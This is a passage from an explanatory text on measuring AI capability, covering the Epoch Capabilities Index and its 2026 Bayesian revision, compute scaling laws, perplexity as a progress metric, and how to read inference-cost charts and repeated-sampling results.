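Among models that were the best available at release, estimated capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A year's progress is therefore about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5. The fit used no release dates or compute data, so the roughly straight line over time was not built into it.

The trend is only roughly linear. Capability rose by 0.21 units in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.84 in the next 14. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one change in slope, the slope increased in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The average slope also depends on the starting date. The main analysis begins in 2023, and adding the sparse results from earlier years lowers the average to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the main analysis's interval.

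The method predicts scores fairly well given how simple it is. When Ho and colleagues tested the formula on scores left out of the fit, its typical error was about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to place a model within a range of several years, but not to tell which of two closely matched models is better.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a count of 41 benchmarks, which predates the November 2026 revision. The index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. The frontier has advanced at a similar rate, 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models, though Epoch AI found only 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

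The index also helps explain why some benchmarks saturate so quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the best models would cover that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. The same underlying progress would look like a sudden leap on ARC-AGI and a slow climb on WeirdML.

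### Where the method is weakest

The most obvious simplification is to give each model a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two numbers per model explain most of the variation. The first is close to general capability, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

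Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. To compute them, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks of one field (*Domain-specific ECI*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra scores of 166 in general, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra in general, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. On these benchmarks, a software company that used the general index to choose between the two would have picked the model that is weaker at software engineering.

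Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are less reliable than those for old ones, and probably too high. When nearly all models score close to zero, many combinations of slope and difficulty fit the results about equally well. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.5 and scores 2 percent. If the slope is 2, the benchmark's difficulty is 4.4, and the best score will reach 50 percent in three and a half years if capability grows by 0.55 units a year. If the slope is 4, the difficulty is 3.5 and reaching 50 percent will take less than two years. Predictions of when models will master a new benchmark are therefore unreliable when they are based on its first few low scores.

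The choice of benchmarks could also bias the result. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times on random subsets of their benchmarks and got a median trend of 0.54 units a year, with 95 percent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single benchmark. But every subset came from the same collection, which probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, and refitting on subsets can't detect a bias that the whole collection shares.

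One such bias would arise if developers trained their models for the tests they advertise. To check for it, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks for which a leading lab had published a score with recent benchmarks for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups contained only nine and ten benchmarks, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

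Using average scores instead of individual questions also has drawbacks. If someone split a benchmark in half and entered both halves, it would count twice without any new data. In a least-squares fit, a score on a 50-question test also counts as much as a score on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions. Question-level results would fix both problems and let analysts find faulty questions, but developers often publish only the average. Ho and colleagues accepted these drawbacks to cover more benchmarks and a longer period.

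### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the reasons were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison between models. The logistic formula stayed the same and still gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope.

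The original method found one best set of values. It set error bars by a rule of thumb, based on how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5 percent worse. The new method estimates a joint probability distribution for all the values. Each model's index is the average of its distribution, and Epoch AI reports a 90 percent interval around it. Every random draw from the joint distribution includes a capability for every model, so an analyst can count how often one model's capability is higher than another's. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

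The revision also changed how much each score counts. Least squares penalizes a two-point miss equally at 50 and at 98 percent. The new method assumes that scores scatter around the prediction μ with a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level at a score of 50 percent. At 98 percent the scatter is only 28 percent as large as at 50, so a two-point miss there is much stronger evidence that the estimate is off. Noisy benchmarks now have less influence than consistent ones.

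When scores near the ceiling get more weight, the treatment of perfect scores matters more. The new method uses a beta distribution, which covers everything between 0 and 100 percent but excludes both ends, so Epoch AI first replaces any score above 99.9 percent with 99.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to this less than two weeks after the change. The cutoff is hard to justify from data, because a model that answers all 500 questions of a benchmark correctly may have a true success rate of anything from about 99.4 percent upward. Its log-odds could therefore be 5.1 or far higher; 99.9 percent corresponds to 6.9, and 99.99 percent to 9.2.

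The benchmarks' ceilings still limit the index, even though the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores are between 10 and 90 percent. A future model that scored above 90 percent on all but three benchmarks would get no index value until someone tested it on harder ones. So far, new benchmarks have come out in time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a week after the revision.

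Uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the two reference models, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition. Before the revision, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals five to six months of progress at 14 points a year. The second-best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was less than one point behind.

### How much of the straight line comes from the formula

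Ho and colleagues kept dates out of their fit, but the logistic function determines how much capability a given gain in score is worth, and that affects the shape of any trend. A small change of notation shows how much. Let *X* = e^*C* and *Y* = e^*D*. The formula then becomes

score = *X*^α / (*X*^α + *Y*^α)

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. If *X* is the measure of capability, GPT-4 has 5.0 and GPT-5 has 14.2, and the frontier grows by 73 percent a year. Capability that rose linearly now rises exponentially. No benchmark result could favor one description over the other, because their predictions never differ.

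The data support the claim that the best models' log-odds on a benchmark of slope α rise by about 0.55α a year, whether the benchmark is easy or hard. With a slope of 4, the best score goes from 10 to 50 percent in one year and to 90 percent in the next. Benchmark results could have contradicted this claim, but it holds up reasonably well as an average over 2023 to 2025. Calling it linear growth in capability adds the convention that equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of capability.

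Ho and colleagues also tried a formula that does make different predictions, in which the score rises in a straight line with capability and stops at 0 and 100 percent. In cross-validation it explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve, so the two fit about equally well. They did not report a trend over time for the straight-line version, so it is unclear whether the rise of 0.55 units a year would still look steady.

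The straight-line and logistic formulas probably give similar results where models have mid-range scores, because the logistic curve is nearly straight there, but they disagree near the ends. With the same slope in the middle, a benchmark covers 4/α units of capability from 0 to 100 percent under the straight-line formula, but 7.8/α units from 2 to 98 percent under the logistic one. If benchmarks overlap in much the same way along the whole scale, switching formulas mostly changes the unit. Where a stretch of the scale is based on scores near 0 or 100 percent, its length could change by a factor of about two, and this is most likely to affect the newest models.

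The order of the models is the safest conclusion, since any scale that gives better models higher numbers preserves it. The relative size of distant jumps is much less certain. With early data included, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1.0 above GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the first jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, and that sparse data may have distorted the earlier estimates. A scale that compressed high values could also make the second jump the smaller one without changing any predicted scores.

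A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a steady pace does. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so a doubling of the slope remains a doubling. Estimated capability is also closely related to the logarithm of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete (*R*² = 0.85). Because this evidence comes from outside the benchmark scores, it suggests that the spacing is not merely a product of the logistic curve, though the logarithm of task length is a chosen scale too.

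Calculations that use the distances between models need more caution than rankings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a similar capability scale, then re-estimated it without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted AI prices changed by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

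## How capability grows with training compute

A trend over release dates shows how fast the best models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from extra training compute. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and a model with a lower loss usually scores higher on benchmarks. Loss falls with compute along a smooth curve that developers can predict years ahead. The relationship between loss and benchmark scores is much less regular, and most of the surprises come from it.

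### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

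In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute. With *L* for the loss and *F* for the number of operations,

*L* ∝ *F*^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent cut whatever the starting loss. Because the exponent is one twentieth, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. The paper's chart shows the loss falling from about 6 to about 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Because the curve was so regular, developers could use cheap small models to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

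### Ord's scaling paradox

In the Forethought essay, Ord accepts that the curve is reliable but argues that it shows very poor returns. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, doubling it takes a million times the compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data required grows as the 11th power, and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it takes grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3.

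The usual charts make it hard to see how slowly loss falls as compute grows. Both axes are logarithmic, and the line runs from one corner of the frame to the other, so a nearly flat power law looks like a steep one. Only the numbers on the axes show that compute spans many orders of magnitude while loss spans about half of one.

Benchmark results look even worse. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 shows accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rising in a straight line while training compute grows on a logarithmic axis. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which is typical of brute-force methods that try every possible solution. Compute also rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each new model was clearly better, but Ord points out that people in any other field would expect a clear improvement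 from 70 times the resources. They would conclude that the approach was failing if every visible improvement kept requiring that large an increase.

Better algorithms don't change Ord's conclusion. They were estimated at the time to cut the compute needed for a given quality to a third each year. But if each gain took exponentially more compute before an improvement in algorithms, it still does afterwards, only multiplied by a smaller constant. The paradox is that progress can be impressive each year even though it is poor per unit of resource. Ord doesn't think the developers were foolish to continue, because they had enormous room to raise spending, and the systems they hoped to build might repay the cost many times over or even start improving themselves.

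### The part of the loss that no model can remove

The millionfold figure depends on treating zero as the target, and no model can reach a loss of zero on real text. After the words "My favorite city is", even an ideal predictor has to spread its bets. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a separate term for this unpredictability:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*T*^0.28

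Here *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the removable part of the loss.

Training takes roughly 6*NT* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the standard result that, with the best choice, the removable part falls as *F*^(−κ), where *F* is training compute and κ is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. With Hoffmann's values, κ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the removable part therefore takes about 90 times the compute, or 2^(1/0.154).

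Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is removable. About 90 times the compute would reduce the loss to about 1.81, but no amount of compute could halve the total loss to 0.97. Taken literally, then, Ord's test gives a result even worse than a million. But an ideal predictor would also fail this test, so it is a poor way to judge how well AI scales.

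Ord also noticed that Hoffmann's curve bends on log-log axes, and read this as a sign that returns are worse than a power law. That is true of the total loss, but the bend comes from the constant term in the formula, 1.69. The loss that remains after subtracting this constant follows a power law with an exponent three times Kaplan's.

The two laws can describe almost the same curve. At a total loss of 2.5, Hoffmann's formula implies that 0.81 can still be removed. Using 1 percent more compute removes 0.154 percent of that 0.81, or 0.05 percent of the total loss, which matches the rate in Kaplan's law. The match is partly luck, because the teams used different text and split it into tokens differently. Still, the compute multipliers of a million and 90 differ mostly because the first is for halving the total loss and the second is for halving only the removable part.

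The figure of 90 is also uncertain. Nobody can observe the irreducible loss directly, so researchers infer it from where the curve seems to level off, and assuming a higher irreducible loss goes with a larger exponent. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got an irreducible loss of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the figure to about 50. Lu illustrates the removable loss with κ = 0.063, and at that value halving it would take about 60,000 times the compute.

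Much of Ord's case still holds. Halving the sampling error of an opinion poll takes four times as many respondents, so a factor of 50 or 90 is still large by comparison. His argument about algorithms is weaker. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help more as training runs grow, which would change the exponent as well as the constant. In an example with made-up numbers, one design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving kept growing at that rate, Kaplan's exponent would rise from 0.05 to about 0.056. Returns would still diminish, but halving the total loss would take about 260,000 times the compute instead of a million times.

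### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is an average over every token in a text, including easy ones such as commas, while a benchmark usually scores only whole answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a point only if all 20 are right. In the table, the average loss on those tokens halves from each column to the next. Under a power law, each halving takes the same multiple of compute.

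| Average loss per token | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chance of getting a token right (percent) | 67 | 82 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Chance of getting all 20 right (percent) | 0.03 | 1.8 | 14 | 37 | 61 | 78 |

The loss falls at a steady rate. The share of fully correct answers stays near zero, rises by more than 20 percentage points per column in the middle, then slows as it approaches 100 percent. This forms an S-curve on a logarithmic compute axis, entirely because all 20 tokens must be right.

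In 2022, several researchers reported that language models had "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric created many of these jumps. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by exact match, ability seemed to appear abruptly as the models got larger, but the same models improved smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Two strict metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Schaeffer's team also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them strictly.

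A jump in a score is therefore weak evidence of a jump inside the model. It may still matter to a user, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A lenient metric can also hide a change that matters. In the last four columns of the table, the chance of getting each token right rises only from 90 to 99 percent, while the share of usable answers rises from 14 to 78 percent.

On multiple-choice tests, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. A model that raises its probability for the right option from 20 to 30 percent still gets the question wrong if its probability for a tempting wrong option rises from 25 to 35 percent. Developers can therefore predict a future model's loss well, but not its score on a particular benchmark. Average scores over many benchmarks are easier to predict because some of the errors cancel.

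*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows how much the link between scale and performance varies by task. The thesis uses results of open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench. An S-curve in the logarithm of parameter count explained 52 percent of the variation between models on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12 percent on puzzles about who is lying.

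Kearns then combined scaling laws with a measurement model that psychologists use to check construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In the combined model, an AI model's size influences a handful of underlying abilities, which determine its scores along with measurement error. A conventional analysis of the same results had produced one dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the variation shared across tasks and partly reflected model size. The combined model replaced it with several factors, the largest of which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent.

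Most of that change seems to have come from converting the scores to a log-odds scale, because a version that converted the scores but left out model size gave 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant general ability may therefore have been partly a product of the percentage scale. Adding model size did make the statistical model more parsimonious by two standard criteria.

The evidence that the combined model predicts better is thin. Kearns fitted each method to the lower 80 percent of scores on a task and tested it on the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for an earlier method that extracts abilities from scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the combined model and the earlier method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. The poor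 result for size alone is more informative, but size is not the same as compute, since a small model trained on a lot of text can take more operations to train than a large one trained on little.

### From compute to capability

Ho and colleagues skipped the loss and related compute directly to the capability scale they had fitted to benchmark scores:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability and *F* is its training compute. The number *k* determines how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* represents everything else that affects a model's capability at a given level of compute. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but not in method, so the estimate uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. The average value of *k* across the three families was 0.168.

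Multiplying compute by ten adds *k* ln 10, or about 0.39 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so closing that gap with compute alone would take roughly 500 times as much compute (e^(1.05/0.168)). Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, so matching GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 10²⁸, or 20 times as many as Grok 4 used.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it is 0.56 units more capable. In the formula, that entire gain has to come from *b*. Much of the gain probably came from training the model to reason at length before answering, which also makes it use more compute each time it runs.

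On this scale, every equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so Ord's complaint about logarithmic returns applies in full. But capability is measured in log-odds, so the same formula makes the odds of success on a benchmark grow as a power of compute, with an exponent that depends on the benchmark's slope. The compute needed to halve a model's failures therefore varies by benchmark, even within one fitted formula. For a model that already fails rarely, halving failures takes about 62 times the compute on WinoGrande, whose slope is 1, but only 2.8 times on a benchmark with a slope of 4.

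### Algorithmic progress

An increase in *b* has the same effect as more compute. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times fewer operations. Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which means that reaching the same capability took about six times less compute each year.

The uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from *k*. A low *k* means that compute adds little, so better methods must get more of the credit for the progress that took place. The three families give quite different answers:

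| Family | *k* | Capability added by ten times the compute | Compute multiple from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 340 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 190 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6,300 | 20 times (7 to 50) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 520 | 6 times (1 to 50) |

A factor of 1, the bottom of the range, would mean no algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate than of the other two, but had no strong reason to drop it. The other two families alone would put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 250 times the compute. Each family has only four models, so none of these slopes is well established. The formula also assumes that *k* is the same for small and large training runs, which would be wrong if many innovations work better at scale.

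"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for growth in *b*, because *b* also includes the quality of the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's best public recipe and best public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

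If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, far below the central estimate of six. But the estimates measure different things. Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out the later training that produces reasoning models. Their largest runs also used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than Grok 4, so an innovation that helps only in huge runs would hardly show up in their results.

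### Perplexity as a yardstick

Unlike benchmarks, loss doesn't saturate after a year or two, which is a great advantage in measuring progress. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, as a shared metric for comparing developers' models and informing safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

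Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose only from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

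The compute needed to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Suppose it is 0.4 on OpenAI's test data. The reduction would then remove 19 percent of the reducible loss and, with Hoffmann's exponent, take about four times the compute. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, the same reduction would remove 44 percent and take about 42 times the compute. These multiples are only illustrations, because Hoffmann's exponent comes from different data. An unknown ceiling on a benchmark creates the same problem, which gets worse as models approach the limit.

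The measurements also show the loss falling much faster after February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organization METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The fall has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Ord raised the possibility that the fall is a measurement artifact, since the test data comes from OpenAI's own codebase and recent models train on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI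 changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress at the time of the switch, but it is less likely to have caused a fall that began almost two years later.

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, so it can't show whether the 2026 models used more compute to move further along the old curve or moved to a better one. Raschka asks for a chart of loss against compute, which would help to settle the question.

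Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect much of what makes recent models capable. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Mowshowitz likewise notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although they were released almost three years apart. Loss barely changed over that period, while the capability index rose quickly.

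In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with loss breaking from its trend while capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss can't measure this difference because it is based on how well a model predicts existing text, one token at a time.

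Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was more critical of using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development. According to Lorica's summary of the objections, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

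Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. It uses loss and release date to predict the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the rate at the open-weight frontier. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which makes Ord's worry about code somewhat less pressing.

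If the estimate also applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because the 19 models were built without a cap, so their developers had no special reason to look for gains that leave the loss unchanged.

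## Reading charts that put cost on a logarithmic axis

Reinforcement learning also made it worthwhile to let a model compute for longer on each question, so a reasoning model's score depends on how much inference compute it uses. Developers usually plot this as a curve, with the score on a linear vertical axis and compute or dollars on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Ord named this format the "log-x chart" in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). A straight line on a log-x chart means that cost grows exponentially as the score rises linearly. This is easy to misread because the familiar charts of technical progress put the logarithm on the vertical axis, where a straight line means exponentially growing output.

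### The o1 chart

The best-known example is the chart of o1's results in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Both panels show accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, when the model gives one answer per question. The left panel plots accuracy against training compute and has the straight line that Ord used in his scaling paradox. The right panel has a similar line for inference compute.

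In Ord's reading of the right panel, the score rises from about 20 to 80 percent as inference compute increases 100-fold, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. If a score of 20 percent cost $1 per question, 50 percent would cost $10 and 80 percent would cost $100. The line has to flatten soon afterwards, since another 30 points would take the score to 110 percent.

OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. Readers can still estimate the slopes, because each panel visibly covers about a hundredfold range, but they can't tell where that range starts. The chart would look the same if every cost were a thousand times higher, so a score of 80 percent might have cost $0.10 per question or $100.

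The missing numbers also make the two panels look more comparable than they are. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a LessWrong post, points out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but not on every answer. It is also unclear what "training compute" includes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that a similar chart for o1 and its successor o3 probably counts only reinforcement learning, because otherwise many of its points would be versions of o1 that had barely begun pretraining. If reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total, a hundredfold increase along that axis may have raised the total training cost by only about 1 percent.

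### Comparing models whose costs differ

Two curves on a log-x chart can be compared fairly where their cost ranges overlap. In December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, presented results in which a preview of o3 scored far above o1. But the cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest setting, and the expensive one more than 1,000 times as much. Nobody had published scores for the two models at the same cost.

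Even without an overlap, a reader can estimate how much of the gap the extra spending could explain. The lowest o1 score on the chart was 25 percent. At 30 points per tenfold increase, ten times the compute would have raised o1 to about 55 percent. The cheaper o3 setting scored 75.7 percent, and the remaining gap of roughly 20 points comes from the better model and from OpenAI having trained this o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles.

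Extending a line like this often overestimates the older model's performance, because curves typically flatten as thinking time increases, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes. On the first version of ARC-AGI, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 percent at $0.67 a puzzle and 91.5 percent at $0.91, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Raising the cost from $1.04 to $2.33 a puzzle added only half a point, from 92.0 to 92.5 percent.

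### Repeated sampling

The crudest way to spend inference compute is to run a model many times on the same question. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each try has a *p* = 1 percent chance of success, 69 tries give a 50 percent chance of at least one success, and about 230 give 90 percent. Raising the chance from 20 to 80 percent takes about 7 times as many tries (160 instead of 22), and this factor is nearly the same for any small *p*. If all questions on a benchmark were equally hard, a chart of its scores with cost on a logarithmic axis would therefore show a steep S-curve.

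Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. The table compares a benchmark on which every question has a 1 percent success rate with one with five equal-sized groups of questions, which have success rates of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent.

| Tries per question | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, equal difficulty (percent) | 1 | 10 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
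| Solved, mixed difficulty (percent) | 2 | 15 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 93 |

From 10 to 10,000 tries, the mixed benchmark gains 20 points with every tenfold increase, which makes a straight line on a log-x chart. The model doesn't get better at the questions, but each tenfold increase in tries makes it likely to solve the next-hardest group. The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If their success rates spanned three powers of ten instead of five, the gain would be about 33 points per tenfold increase.

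Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured such curves on mathematics and programming benchmarks, with up to 10,000 tries per problem. They called the share of problems solved by at least one try "coverage". On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults to repair, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one try and 56 percent with 250. The best single-try result by any system at the time was 43 percent. If every fault had been equally hard, the model would have solved 97 percent with 20 tries, so its chances must have varied widely between faults.

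Coverage often rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tries. Brown and colleagues modeled it with the formula *c* ≈ exp(*ak*ᵇ), where *c* is coverage, *k* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers, though it fit some curves poorly. Models from the same family had similarly sloped curves, shifted left or right, so a better model mostly needed fewer tries to reach the same coverage. But more tries don't help when the chance of success is practically zero. None of the eight models in Pythia, an older open family, solved any problem from the programming set CodeContests in 10,000 tries.

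Coverage is also useful only if someone can find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Software tests can do that for program repairs, but many mathematics problems have no such check. On a set of competition problems, going from 100 to 10,000 tries raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when Brown and colleagues picked the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

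### Telling reasoning from brute force

On a logarithmic cost axis, both o1's accuracy and the coverage from blind repetition can rise in a straight line from 20 to 80 percent, so a straight line alone can't show that a model is reasoning cleverly. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but thought that OpenAI's published data gave little evidence either way.

The vertical axes offer a bit more evidence than the lines do. The o1 chart shows the accuracy of a single answer, which is harder to raise than coverage because coverage counts a problem as solved if any try succeeds. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's long reasoning, went from 9.3 to 13.4 percent on AIME when it voted among 64 answers, while o1 scored 74.4 percent with one. This comparison doesn't measure how much better o1 was per unit of compute, because one o1 answer takes far more computation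 than one GPT-4o answer, and a vote is a poor substitute for a reliable check. But it suggests that repeating GPT-4o would not have matched o1 on an exam with no answer-checker.

Several tries with a cheaper model can still solve more problems, at a lower total cost, than one try with a more expensive model. In Brown and colleagues' tests, five tries per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues for a total of $10.80, while one try per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for a total of $39.

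### What an improvement is worth

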